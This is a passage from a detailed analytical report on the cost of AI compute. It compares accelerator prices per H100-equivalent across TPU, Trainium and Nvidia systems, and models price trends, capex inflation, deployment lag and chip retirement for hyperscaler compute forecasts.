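| H100 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| GB300 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| TPUv7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Vera Rubin | 6.8 | about 6 |

On this basis, the TPUv7 delivers about 20% more compute per watt than the GB300, and Vera Rubin delivers more than twice as much as either. The two figures for Rubin also imply that one Rubin GPU is worth about 8.8 H100e, close to the 8.4 used for the Rubin prices in the previous section. Morgan Stanley's claim that Nvidia leads by up to eight times is based on comparing Rubin's 4-bit speed with Trainium3's 8-bit speed.

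Memory narrows the TPU's advantage. A TPUv7 has 192 gigabytes, about 100 fewer than a B300. At $15 per gigabyte and a 60% margin, matching the B300's memory would add $3,750 to the chip's price, or $1,600 per H100e.

Rising memory prices also increase the cheaper chip's price by a larger percentage. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory in a TPUv7 costs about $2,900, more than half the cost of making the chip. If memory prices doubled and Broadcom passed on only the added cost, a $12,000 TPU would become 24% more expensive. The same $2,900 would add 9% to the price of a $32,000 Nvidia chip. The $12,000 estimate dates from before the latest memory price increases, so the upper half of the $9,000–12,000 range is safer for 2026.

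Depending on the software, an H100e of TPUs could do more or less work than an H100e of GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that TPUs sustain about 90% of their rated speed on transformers, the design behind most language models, compared with 70–80% for GPUs. At those rates, an H100e of TPUs would do 13–29% more work. But the rates are all far above the 40% that Dean assumes, so they probably describe favorable conditions. A customer whose software was written for Nvidia chips may get much less out of a TPU than Google does.

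### What Amazon says Trainium saves

In a 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs. Trainium3 improves on Trainium2 by another 30–40%. Multiplying the two gives 1.7–1.8 times as much computing per dollar as the GPUs that Trainium2 competed with.

Those GPUs are no longer the relevant comparison. If they were H100s, which cost hyperscalers about $23,700 each including the server, Trainium3 would cost $13,000–14,000 per H100e, excluding the network between servers. That is roughly a third less than Blackwell, but about the same as Vera Rubin.

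Morgan Stanley's figures give a wider range. At half of Blackwell's hardware cost per gigawatt, Trainium3 costs $10,300 per H100e if the bank's power figures cover all IT equipment, and about $16,000 if they cover little more than the chip, as they seem to for the TPUv7. A central figure of $14,000 is consistent with both sources.

Jassy's percentages may describe the prices AWS charges customers, in which case Amazon's own saving could be larger. A bare Trainium2 costs less than a third as much per H100e as an H100, a far bigger gap than 30%. Servers, networking and AWS's profit could explain some of the difference, and Trainium2 may also run further below its rated speed than the H100 does.

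Jassy also expects Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars of capex a year "at scale". With Trainium3 at $14,000 and Blackwell at $20,000, each dollar spent on Trainium replaces $1.43 of Nvidia spending and saves 43 cents. To save $20 billion a year, Amazon would have to buy about $47 billion of Trainium a year. That is more than half of its likely AI hardware budget for 2026, so the saving is more likely to reach that size in later years.

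On its October call with investors, Amazon said customers had saved over $2 billion in the quarter by using its Trainium and Graviton chips. This figure doesn't help price Trainium, because the savings went to customers and the total includes Graviton, an ordinary processor. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy also described owning the chip as a structural cost advantage for AWS.

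### Blending the prices

Custom and Nvidia chips blend in the same way as Blackwell and Rubin: split the budget by dollars, divide each part by its own price, and add the results. Suppose the hypothetical company with $60 billion for AI hardware spends half of it on TPUs at $10,000 per H100e and half on Nvidia systems at $20,000:

- TPUs: $30 billion ÷ $10,000 = 3.0 million H100e
- Nvidia: $30 billion ÷ $20,000 = 1.5 million H100e
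- Total: 4.5 million H100e, at an average of $13,300

Averaging the two prices gives $15,000 and only 4.0 million H100e, which is 11% too few. If *s* is the share of dollars spent on custom chips, the correct average is:

average price = 1 ÷ (s ÷ custom price + (1 − s) ÷ Nvidia price)

The $15,000 average would be correct if custom chips made up half of the H100e instead of half of the spending. Published shares are often shares of the number of chips, which differ from both because some chips are faster than others.

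The dollar split between TPUs and Nvidia hardware is also an estimate. Google's $12.5 billion of TPU chips in 2025 comes to about $27 billion after adding servers and networking at the 2024 ratio. Its $18 billion of purchases from Nvidia comes to $19–27 billion after adding other suppliers' parts. TPUs were therefore about 50–60% of Google's AI hardware spending.

Amazon received about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, which cost about $4.4 billion, or $9.5 billion with the same markup. Its purchases from Nvidia were about as large as Google's, so Trainium was perhaps a quarter to a third of the total. Both shares have probably risen since. Microsoft and Meta have much smaller custom programs, so an Nvidia price is close enough for them.

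### TPUs that Google doesn't keep

Until recently, Google owned every TPU and rented them out through its cloud. It now sells some of them, a change that Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported in July. A TPU's cost can therefore end up in three places:

| How the user gets the TPU | Where the cost appears | In Google's capex? |
|---|---|---|
| Rents it from Google Cloud | Google's property and equipment | Yes |
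| Buys a system from Google | Google's inventory, then the buyer's accounts | No |
| Buys it from Broadcom | The accounts of the buyer or its financing company | No |

When Google sells a system, its cost moves from inventory to cost of revenues. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists inventory and depreciation on the company's own technical infrastructure as separate items within cost of revenues.

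These sales will matter more next year. In July, Alphabet expected only a small part of the revenue from TPU sales to arrive in 2026 and much more in 2027, according to StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers and has arranged to supply systems through Oracle and Crux AI, an infrastructure provider. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS from late 2027, which will create the same problem with Trainium.

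A projection that starts from TPU production or Broadcom's revenue, unlike one that starts from Google's capex, needs to subtract the TPUs sold to others. Some analysts forecast more than 4 million TPUs for 2026, and Anthropic's planned gigawatt of capacity would take about 600,000 of them. Assigning all 4 million to Google would overstate its TPU purchases by about 18%, before counting any other buyer.

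Outside buyers also pay more than Google does. Three reported deals for Anthropic give very different prices:

- Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* reports that Broadcom would sell Anthropic about 400,000 TPUv7 chips for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each.
- Anthropic's orders from Broadcom reached $21 billion by early 2026. If they cover the planned gigawatt, that is $35,000 per chip.
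- The $34.5 billion of debt that Epoch AI describes pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. At exactly one gigawatt, it would be $57,500 per chip.

The deals may cover different amounts of equipment, and the last may include newer TPUs. For outside deals, starting from power is safer than starting from dollars. A gigawatt of TPUv7 systems provides about 1.4 million H100e. Dividing the $34.5 billion by a Google-like price of $10,000 per H100e would give 3.45 million, about two and a half times as many.

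### Fixed budget or fixed compute target

Cheaper chips can lead to more compute or to less spending. Lee and Greenbaum argue that the outcome depends on how buyers respond to price. A company that needs a fixed amount of compute will spend less when chips get cheaper. If lower prices encourage larger models and wider use, spending stays about the same and the company gets more compute.

Suppose the hypothetical company's average price falls from $20,000 to $15,000 per H100e:

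| Response | Spending | H100e bought |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | $60 billion | 3.0 million |
| Fixed budget | $60 billion | 4.0 million |
| Fixed compute target | $45 billion | 3.0 million |
| In between | $52 billion | 3.5 million |

The last row assumes that compute purchases are proportional to price^(−0.5). An exponent of −1 gives the fixed-budget case, and 0 gives the fixed-target case. If the exponent is below −1, cheaper chips increase total spending.

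Lee and Greenbaum's baseline is closer to the fixed budget. They think that could change if inference becomes a larger part of AI work and buyers become more sensitive to its cost. Amazon seems to be using its savings to buy more hardware. Jassy's promise of capex savings sounds like a fixed compute target, but the company has raised its 2026 guidance and expects to spend more in 2027.

For a year covered by guidance, a fixed budget is the right assumption. The company knew which chips it planned to buy when it set the figure, so subtracting Trainium's savings from Amazon's $220 billion would count them twice. The choice of assumption matters more in later years, when the forecaster has to project spending and prices together.

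Neither case applies if a company runs out of power first. A gigawatt of IT power can run about 1.4 million H100e of TPUv7 systems, whether they cost $9,000 or $12,000 per H100e. A lower price then saves the company money, but it can use the savings to add computing power only by building more data centers or switching to chips that do more computation per watt.

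## Projecting the price of compute into future years

The prices above are for equipment that a hyperscaler can order now. A forecast for 2027 or later also needs an assumption about how much more compute a dollar will buy each year. If the compute share stays the same, growth in compute purchases is growth in spending multiplied by growth in compute per dollar. With 70% more spending and 30% more compute per dollar, purchases grow 2.2 times. For purchases to triple, spending has to grow 2.3 times if a dollar buys 30% more compute, but only 1.9 times if it buys 60% more.

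An assumption that each dollar of capex buys 30% more compute every year would have been too low for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold that year, while capex grew 1.7-fold, which implies that a dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as in 2024 (2.7 ÷ 1.7). Whether to expect a factor of 1.3 or 1.6 in later years depends on where the extra compute in 2025 came from.

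### Why a dollar bought so much more in 2025

Epoch AI also publishes quarterly estimates of how much buyers spent on each AI chip and how much performance they got per dollar. Adding up the quarters gives totals for each year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars | $120 billion | $196 billion | 1.63 times |
| Performance per dollar, as published (H100 in 2025 = 1) | 1.09 | 2.08 | 1.91 times |
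| Performance per dollar, with the GB300 at its 8-bit speed | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1.68 times |

The published figures imply that the computing power sold grew 3.1 times (1.63 × 1.91), compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7 times in H100e. The difference seems to come from the GB300. This series multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, and it apparently uses the GB300's 4-bit speed, which Nvidia raised by half without raising the 8-bit speed. The series then implies a GB300 price of about $42,000, whereas using the 8-bit speed would give $28,000, well below the $37,000 implied for the older GB200. With the GB300 at its 8-bit speed, compute grows 1.63 × 1.68 = 2.7 times, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

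So a change in the mix of chips can explain the whole gap. The GB200 and GB300 went from 6% of chip spending in 2024 to 66% in 2025, while the H100 and H200 fell from 64% to 10%. Part of the gain in performance per dollar came from the decline of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules. US hyperscalers had no reason to buy the H20, and excluding it lowers the gain from 68% to 60%.

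Before adjusting for inflation, spending on AI chips grew about 67%, almost exactly as fast as hyperscaler capex, so there is little sign that chips took a larger share of capex. But the chip figures cover every buyer, and the five hyperscalers' share of the world's compute was rising, so their own chip spending probably grew somewhat faster.

A possible lag in recording purchases makes all these growth rates less certain. If hyperscalers record a chip in capex one quarter after Nvidia records the sale, their 2025 capex covers chips sold from October 2024 to September 2025. Chip spending over those twelve months was 79% higher than in the previous twelve, compared with 63% growth for calendar year 2025. The lag changes the growth rate because growth was slowing sharply; it would have no effect if growth were steady.

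### Choosing a long-run trend

The simplest way to project a price is to assume a past trend will continue. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the performance a dollar buys has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still uses that figure.

This figure needs two adjustments before it can go into the formula. First, it is in constant dollars, while capex guidance is in nominal dollars. In nominal dollars, the trend is 45% a year. Second, it includes the GB300's 4-bit speed. Refitting the same twelve quarters with the GB300's 8-bit speed gives 40% in constant dollars, or about 37% in nominal dollars. An older Epoch AI analysis found similar rates, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.46 years for all GPUs (33% a year) and every 2.07 years for machine-learning GPUs (40%).

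The confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty about any single year. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell replaced Hopper. A trend line through one such jump gives a reasonable average, but it can't show when the next jump will come or how large it will be.

Epoch AI's series also covers bare chips. Their price falls from $12,600 per H100e for the GB200 to $8,400 for Vera Rubin, so a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute. With the server and network included, the gain is closer to 1.4 times. Another Epoch AI comparison includes much of the non-chip cost by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight.

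Shifting spending toward custom chips also lowers the average price of compute, even if no chip gets cheaper. Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU v6e made up about 7% of chip spending in 2025 but 20% of the computing power, partly because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. A forecaster who already models custom chips separately, with their own price and share of spending, would count this shift twice by applying the industry-wide trend to each price.

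Some published price trends measure something other than the price of hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. That decline includes better models that need less computation, so it is a poor guide to the price of a server. Putting even the lower figure into the formula would make compute purchases grow 8.5-fold on 70% more spending. Rental prices are misleading in the opposite direction. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, which Epoch AI links to tight supply, but the price of buying the same GPU may have risen much less.

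### How the number format changes the answer

Designers have improved low-precision arithmetic faster than high-precision arithmetic, so the trend depends on the format. Here are the system prices from earlier sections, including the network, divided by each GPU's speed relative to an H100:

| GPU | Price with server and network | Per H100e, 16-bit | Per H100e, 8-bit | Per H100e, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
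| GB200 | $47,200 | $18,900 | $18,700 | $18,700 |
| GB300 | $56,000 | | $22,100 | $14,800 |
| Vera Rubin | $110,000 | $18,300 | $13,100 | $8,700 |

The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the 4-bit column compares chips with it by multiplying speed by the number of bits. Rubin's 16-bit price is based on Dean's April 2025 guess that the chip would be six times as fast as an H100 in that format. Its 8-bit price is based on the cautious estimate of 8.4 H100e.

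Moving from the GB200 to Rubin gives a buyer 2.15 times as much 4-bit compute per dollar, 1.43 times as much 8-bit compute, and almost no more 16-bit compute if Dean's guess was right. The GB300 provides less 8-bit compute per dollar than the GB200. A developer that runs its models in 4-bit formats gets the larger gain, but a forecast in 8-bit H100e should not include it.

Many long-run series avoid the problem by using a single number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed throughout, which keeps chips from different decades comparable but leaves out much of what made recent chips better for AI. Epoch AI finds that the raw speed of GPUs has grown only about 20% a year, and it treats lower-precision formats and tensor cores (circuits specialized for AI arithmetic) as a separate source of improvement.

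In a series that rates every chip in its fastest number format, rated performance roughly doubles each time designers halve the number of bits. This seems unlikely to continue for long, because a 2-bit number has only four possible values.

### Using product roadmaps

For the next year or two, known products are a better guide to the price of compute than a trend. The main question for 2027 is how quickly Vera Rubin replaces Blackwell. Rubin had little effect on 2026. At Microsoft, the GB300 still made up most new GPU deployments in October, and the first Rubin GPUs had only just arrived, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

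Suppose Rubin gets 10% of spending on Nvidia systems in 2026 and 70% in 2027, at $13,100 per H100e against $20,500 for Blackwell. The average price then falls from $19,400 to $14,700, and a dollar buys 1.32 times as much. Three assumptions could change this:

| Change | Gain in compute per dollar, 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.32 |
| Rubin gets only 50% of spending in 2027 | 1.21 |
| All system prices rise 4–14% | 1.16–1.27 |
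| Rubin is worth 12.6 H100e instead of 8.4 | 1.7 |

The table uses the price increases that Nvidia's margin guidance seemed to imply in the section on its prices. These increases are likely, so about 1.2 is a better central estimate for Nvidia systems in 2027 than 1.32 or the long-run trend. The high figure depends on Rubin's 8-bit speed, which a forecaster can look up once Nvidia's final specifications are available.

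Roadmaps for custom chips matter less at companies that buy few of those chips. In July, Microsoft reported that its Maia 200 chip had 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware in its fleet. If Maia accounted for 10% of Microsoft's spending on AI hardware, the company would get only 3% more compute per dollar.

### Building up a price from costs

Beyond the published roadmap, a forecaster can estimate what a future chip will cost to make and add the seller's margin. Take a hypothetical successor to Rubin that is twice as fast. Rubin's chip price of about $70,000 and a 75% margin imply a manufacturing cost of $17,500. If the successor costs 40% more to make and its server and network cost $50,000, up from $40,000, the price depends on Nvidia's margin as follows:

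| | Rubin | Successor, 75% margin | Successor, 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost | $17,500 | $24,500 | $24,500 |
| Chip price | $70,000 | $98,000 | $81,700 |
| Price with server and network | $110,000 | $148,000 | $131,700 |
| Price per H100e | $13,100 | $8,800 | $7,800 |

A dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute with Rubin's successor as with Rubin if the margin is the higher one, and 1.7 times as much if it is the lower one. If the successor takes two years to replace Rubin, compute per dollar grows by 22% or 29% a year, respectively.

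Every number for the successor chip is an assumption, so this approach is no more certain than extrapolating a trend. But it lets a forecaster test the effects of specific changes, such as a fall in Nvidia's margin or a rise in the price of memory, which a trend line combines. It also shows that doubling a chip's speed does not halve the price of compute when the new chip costs more to make.

### Dean's price forecast

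Dean's April 2025 forecast for AI 2027 is a useful test because it gave a price for each year. Its prices are total cost of ownership, so they should cover at least the building and power supply as well as the hardware. The table compares them with the full cost of Nvidia systems from earlier sections, using the same mix of Blackwell and Rubin as above and about $19,000 per H100e for Rubin.

| Year | Dean's cost per H100e | Gain in compute per dollar | Nvidia systems at recent prices |
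|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $50,000 | | |
| 2024 | $40,000 | 1.25 | |
| 2025 | $25,000 | 1.60 | about $32,000 |
| 2026 | $20,000 | 1.25 | about $30,000 |
| 2027 | $15,000 | 1.33 | about $22,000 |

Dean correctly expected a big improvement in 2025, but the forecast costs are about a quarter to a third below the Nvidia figures. A TPUv7 data center, however, costs roughly $18,000–21,000 per H100e ($9,000–12,000 for the hardware and about $8,600 for the building and power), in line with Dean's figure for 2026.

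Most of the error seems to be in the cost of buildings. Dean separately projected that hyperscalers would spend $20,000–23,000 per H100e on AI servers in 2025, close to the $19,000–22,000 cost of Blackwell systems with networking. Subtracting Dean's server projection from the $25,000 total leaves only $2,000–5,000 for everything else, but Bernstein's breakdown of a GB200 data center puts building and power at about $13,700 per H100e.

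Dean's projected cost of compute falls by a factor of 3.3 over four years, or 1.35 a year, the same rate at which the forecast assumes chip efficiency will grow. But that efficiency is speed per unit of chip area, not per dollar. Multiplying each year's cost by the assumed efficiency gives $30,000–36,000 for an H100-sized area of chip in every year from 2023 to 2027. The forecast therefore holds only if a given area of AI chip, with everything it needs to run, costs about the same each year. More expensive memory breaks that assumption, even if chip efficiency improves exactly as Dean expected.

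### Component inflation in 2026

Higher component prices account for a good deal of the increase in 2026 guidance. The companies gave these reasons:

| Company | Guidance | Amount due to higher prices | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $190 billion, given in April | about $25 billion | Component prices |
| Amazon | $200 billion to $220 billion, July | $20 billion | Memory |
| Meta | $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion, April | more than half of $10 billion | Component prices and, to a lesser extent, data center costs |
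| Alphabet | $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, July | none given | Demand and faster delivery of capacity |

Fortune (2026) reports the same explanation for Amazon's increase that Amazon gave on its earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The reasons for the other two increases come from Meta (2026) and w.media's *AI infrastructure demand pushes Alphabet’s 2026 capex guidance to US$ 205 billion* (2026).

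The identified price effects total $50–55 billion, or about 7% of the four companies' October guidance. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all gave guidance in January, and their combined total had risen about $55 billion by October. Higher prices account for $25–30 billion of that increase, roughly half. The true share may be larger, because Alphabet buys memory in the same market and may also be paying more, though it has not disclosed a price effect.

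The price increase is much steeper for equipment alone. Microsoft's chief financial officer said in April that the price effect falls mainly on short-lived assets, which were about two-thirds of capex. If the full $25 billion price effect fell on these assets, Microsoft was paying $127 billion for equipment that would have cost $102 billion at the old prices, an increase of about 25%. The 25% covers ordinary servers and storage as well as AI hardware, so the price of AI servers alone could have risen by more or less.

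In the growth formula, a price increase affects all three factors, including the compute share. Suppose that a company spends $50 billion on AI hardware and $50 billion on everything else, and the hardware then becomes 20% more expensive. To buy the same chips, it has to spend $60 billion, so its capex rises to $110 billion:

- Capex grows 1.10 times.
- The compute share rises from 50% to 54.5%, or 1.09 times.
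- Compute per dollar falls to 1 ÷ 1.20, or 0.83 times.

The product is 1.00 because the company has bought no additional compute. A forecaster who updates capex but keeps the old share and price will report 10% growth. One who also updates the share, perhaps from a new company disclosure, will report 20% growth.

A forecaster can correct for higher memory prices either by dividing full guidance by a compute price that includes them, or by removing their effect from guidance and dividing by the old compute price. Doing both would correct twice. The first method is usually easier because only Microsoft and Amazon have given a dollar figure for the effect.

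The same problem affects projections for 2027. 金融界's *TrendForce上调九大云巨头资本开支预测 今年总额将超9570亿美元* (2026) reports that TrendForce, a market research firm, expects nine large cloud companies to increase capex by 60% that year, to $1.53 trillion. The article cautions that upward revisions to capex do not entirely reflect decisions to invest more.

### Compounding to 2030

Small differences in the yearly gain become large over four years. The table shows how much compute a dollar buys relative to 2026, and what happens to the average Nvidia system price of $19,400 per H100e:

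| Yearly gain | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Price per H100e in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | $13,300 |
| 1.3 times | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | $6,800 |
| 1.6 times | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 | $3,000 |

The slow case looks too pessimistic. Vera Rubin systems already cost $12,500–13,700 per H100e, so a 2030 average of $13,300 would mean almost no progress after Rubin, or progress that rising component prices and margins cancel out. The fast case would require more than three further improvements as large as the one from Blackwell to Rubin, all in wide use by 2030. An improvement of 1.3 times a year would require only one and a half, which seems much more realistic.

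The yearly gains don't have to be equal. If compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.15 in 2027, while memory is scarce, and by 1.35 in each of the next three years, it reaches 2.8 times its 2026 level in 2030. That is almost the same as with a steady 1.3 per year, but the 2027 figure is 12% lower. A temporary memory shortage therefore matters a lot to a forecast for 2027 and much less to one for 2030, as long as prices come back down.

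The uncertainty is also smaller for total compute bought than for the final year's purchases. With a constant budget, a company buys 4.5 times as much compute in the fast case as in the slow case in 2030, but only 2.6 times as much over 2026 to 2030 combined, because the two cases start at the same price.

Growth in spending would multiply the gains. If spending grows 70% a year, it would be 8.4 times its 2026 level in 2030, and compute purchases would be 12, 24 or 55 times as large in the three cases. At 20% a year, compute purchases would be 3, 6 or 14 times as large.

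The industry may not be able to manufacture as much compute as the larger projections imply. Dean expects limits on silicon wafer production to slow the growth of AI chip output after 2027, from 1.65 times a year to around 1.25 times. With chips improving 1.35 times a year, new compute would then grow about 1.7 times a year, however much hyperscalers were willing to spend. If their budgets were still growing 70% a year, a dollar would buy no more compute than the year before, because chip prices would rise as fast as chip performance.

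## Allowing for the delay between spending and working compute

Dividing spending by price gives the number of H100e a company buys in a year, but some of those chips won't be running yet when the year ends. The deployment lag is the time between the sale of an accelerator and its first useful work in a data center. A forecast of usable compute has to allow for this lag and, over longer periods, for old chips the company switches off.

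### From an empty site to working chips

A company that builds its own data center pays for it in stages, and the stages enter capex at different times. The waiting times in this table are rough:

| Stage | When it becomes capex | Time until chips work there |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building shell | As the company pays for construction | About a year, sometimes much longer |
| Power and cooling | As the company pays for equipment and installation | Several months |
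| Servers and network | On delivery, or on payment if the figure is for cash capex | Weeks to a few months |

A building on a finance lease can instead enter capex all at once, as at Microsoft.

Epoch AI tracks the construction of large US data centers through satellite images and permits. It allows 150 days after the roof is finished for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network before the site starts operating. If power or cooling is still missing after 150 days, it waits for evidence of both before counting the site as operating.

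Suppose construction starts in mid-2026 and the roof is finished on March 1, 2027. Under Epoch AI's assumption, the site starts operating at the end of July 2027. The company pays for much of the building in 2026 and for the servers in 2027, so the construction spending in its 2026 capex provides space for chips in its 2027 capex. The chips it buys in 2026 go mostly into buildings it started earlier.

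Chip production for this site has to begin before the building is ready. Epoch AI assumes that manufacturers need about 12 weeks before a sale to make the main silicon, and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. If Nvidia sells the chips three months before they start running, their production begins in early February, before the building's roof is finished. If construction later falls behind, it may be too late to postpone the chips.

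A site's first day of operation can also be a poor guide to its compute, because chips can come online in stages. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had its first 110,000 Blackwell GPUs online by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026. Some companies call a site operational when it starts drawing power, and others when a cluster of chips comes online.

### How long delivered chips take to start work

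Detailed evidence on the lag is scarce. The best comes from CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. In May 2025, it reported that installation took about three months, from delivery of the hardware to its first revenue. By the end of the year, it was deploying chips within weeks.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two figures are measured from different starting points. CoreWeave later said it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwell GPUs within weeks of getting access to the data center infrastructure the GPUs needed. Any time they spent in storage before that would count toward the earlier figure but not the later one.

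The cost of idle equipment is still a good reason to think the lag became shorter. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts of capacity in the last quarter of 2025, enough for roughly 115,000–125,000 Blackwell GPUs. At $30,000–40,000 each, those GPUs would have tied up $3.5–5 billion if CoreWeave had bought them all a quarter early. Epoch AI therefore models CoreWeave's lag as one quarter in the first half of 2025, 0.8 quarters in the third quarter and 0.4 quarters (about five weeks) in the fourth.

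Hyperscalers disclose less about this delay. In October 2026, Microsoft said that in its biggest regions it had cut the time from a GB300's arrival to its first use by about 20% in one quarter. It didn't say how long the wait had been, so the cut could be from ten weeks to eight or from five weeks to four.

New products can take longer to get working. In early 2025, overheating in GB200 racks reportedly delayed many installations for months after cloud companies had received the servers. Vera Rubin could have similar trouble. Nvidia's first $20 billion of Rubin sales comes to about 1.5 million H100e at the system price estimated earlier. Microsoft had only just received its first Rubin GPUs when the quarter of those sales ended, so probably few of the 1.5 million H100e were working by then.

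For the industry as a whole, Epoch AI assumes a lag of 0.5 to 2 quarters, with a median of about one. The lag starts when the seller books the revenue, which for Nvidia is often before the server maker assembles the server and ships it to the hyperscaler.

A projection based on capex should therefore use a shorter lag than one based on Nvidia's sales. If the lag from Nvidia's sale to working compute is 13 weeks, and assembly and shipping take 6 of them, only 7 weeks remain after the hyperscaler receives the server and records it in capex. Using all 13 would count the assembly and shipping time twice.

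### Why a short lag removes so much compute

Epoch AI roughly estimates that chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to start working, the working stock at that point was the amount sold by the end of September, or about 16 million. If they take two quarters, it was about 12 million. The two-quarter lag reduces the total by 40% because about 8 million H100e were sold in the second half of the year.

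If the stock grows by a factor of *k* each year and the lag is *L* years, then, ignoring retirements:

working share = 1 ÷ k^L

| Yearly growth of the stock | Working share, one-quarter lag | Working share, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 94% | 88% |
| 2 times | 84% | 71% |
| 2.5 times | 80% | 63% |
| 3 times | 76% | 58% |

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and the last row of the table is close to Epoch AI's 80% and 60%. More recently, Epoch AI has found that the compute added each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If the stock grows at the same rate, assuming a lag of two quarters instead of one lowers the estimate of working compute by about a fifth.

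The lag affects the amount added in a period as well as the stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPU compute doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. With a one-quarter lag, the TPU compute that came into use in the third quarter was the 1 million H100e shipped in the second.

As long as growth and the lag are steady, working compute grows at the same rate as purchases but stays lower. When the share of chips that are working rises, working compute grows faster than purchases. In Epoch AI's model of Meta, the company's own chips grew 2.8 times during 2025, from 829,000 to 2.31 million H100e. The working share rose from 68% to 74%, so working compute grew 3.1 times. Both shares come from assumed lags, not from a count of Meta's running chips, so they can't be used to check those lags.

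A single typical lag can also mislead when some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives the extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start at once. Apply that to a stock that grew from 6.7 million to 20 million H100e in a year:

- Under the median lag of one year, 6.7 million are working.
- Under the average lag of eight months, about 9.6 million are working.
- In fact, a third of the 20 million and two-thirds of the 6.7 million are working, or 11.1 million in total.

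Both shortcuts give too low a number because the chips that start working immediately include many of the newest purchases. Real delays are probably much less uneven than this, so a single lag is good enough for most projections.

### Updating the stock

To get from a year's additions to the total stock, a forecaster applies this rule once for each year:

stock at year-end = stock a year earlier + additions − retirements

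For owned chips, additions are purchases. For working chips, they are the chips that start work during the year.

Take a hypothetical company whose purchases grow 2.5 times a year until they reach 3 million H100e in 2026, then stay there. The table shows what it owns if it retires chips after four years or after six (in millions of H100e):

| Year | Additions | Retired, four-year life | Stock, four-year life | Retired, six-year life | Stock, six-year life |
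|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.0 | 0.08 | 4.9 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 2027 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 7.7 | 0.03 | 7.9 |
| 2028 | 3.0 | 0.48 | 10.2 | 0.08 | 10.9 |
| 2029 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 12.0 | 0.19 | 13.7 |
| 2030 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 12.0 | 0.48 | 16.2 |
| 2031 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 12.0 | 1.20 | 18.0 |

In 2026, the service life changes the stock by only 2%, because chips old enough to retire are a tiny part of the total. By 2031, the stock is 50% larger with the longer life. With a four-year life, the company spends its whole budget from 2030 onward on replacing chips, so its stock stops growing. If purchases kept growing 2.5-fold each year, the gap would stay at about 2%.

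After a few years of rapid growth, the oldest chips make up only a small share of a company's compute. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave, for example, added 44,200 H100s in 2023, which were about 6% of its working compute by the end of 2025. CoreWeave planned to double its power capacity in 2026, so retiring all of those H100s in 2027, after four years, would remove an even smaller share of its fleet.

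### How long chips stay in service

Companies depreciate chips, spreading their cost over several years in their accounts. Lee and Greenbaum put the usual period for AI chips at four to six years, compared with about 20 for data center buildings and 25 or more for power infrastructure. They also test chip lives from three to seven years. Their estimate of $494 billion of compute spending in 2026 would add $165 billion a year to companies' expenses with a three-year life and $71 billion with a seven-year life.

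Those figures greatly affect profits, but they don't determine how long a chip runs. A company can keep running a chip after writing off its full cost, or switch it off sooner. Once the company has paid for the chip, it has a reason to keep it running as long as the income from it exceeds the running costs.

The rent for an H100 could fall by about 90% before it failed to cover the chip's electricity. Epoch AI assumes a rental price of $2 an hour in 2025 and IT power of about 1.5 kilowatts. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about 15 cents an hour, or somewhat more with cooling. The actual minimum rent would be higher because owners also pay for repairs and staff.

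According to Lee and Greenbaum, rental prices for A100s and H100s are high enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. They caution that today's shortage of compute could be keeping prices high, in which case the prices may not last.

Anthropic's decision in May 2026 to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center is also good evidence that older chips remain in strong demand after Blackwell's arrival, since most of the site's more than 220,000 GPUs are from the Hopper generation. But the first of these GPUs started work only in September 2024, so the deal is weak evidence about how long they will last. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, is a better test of a six-year life.

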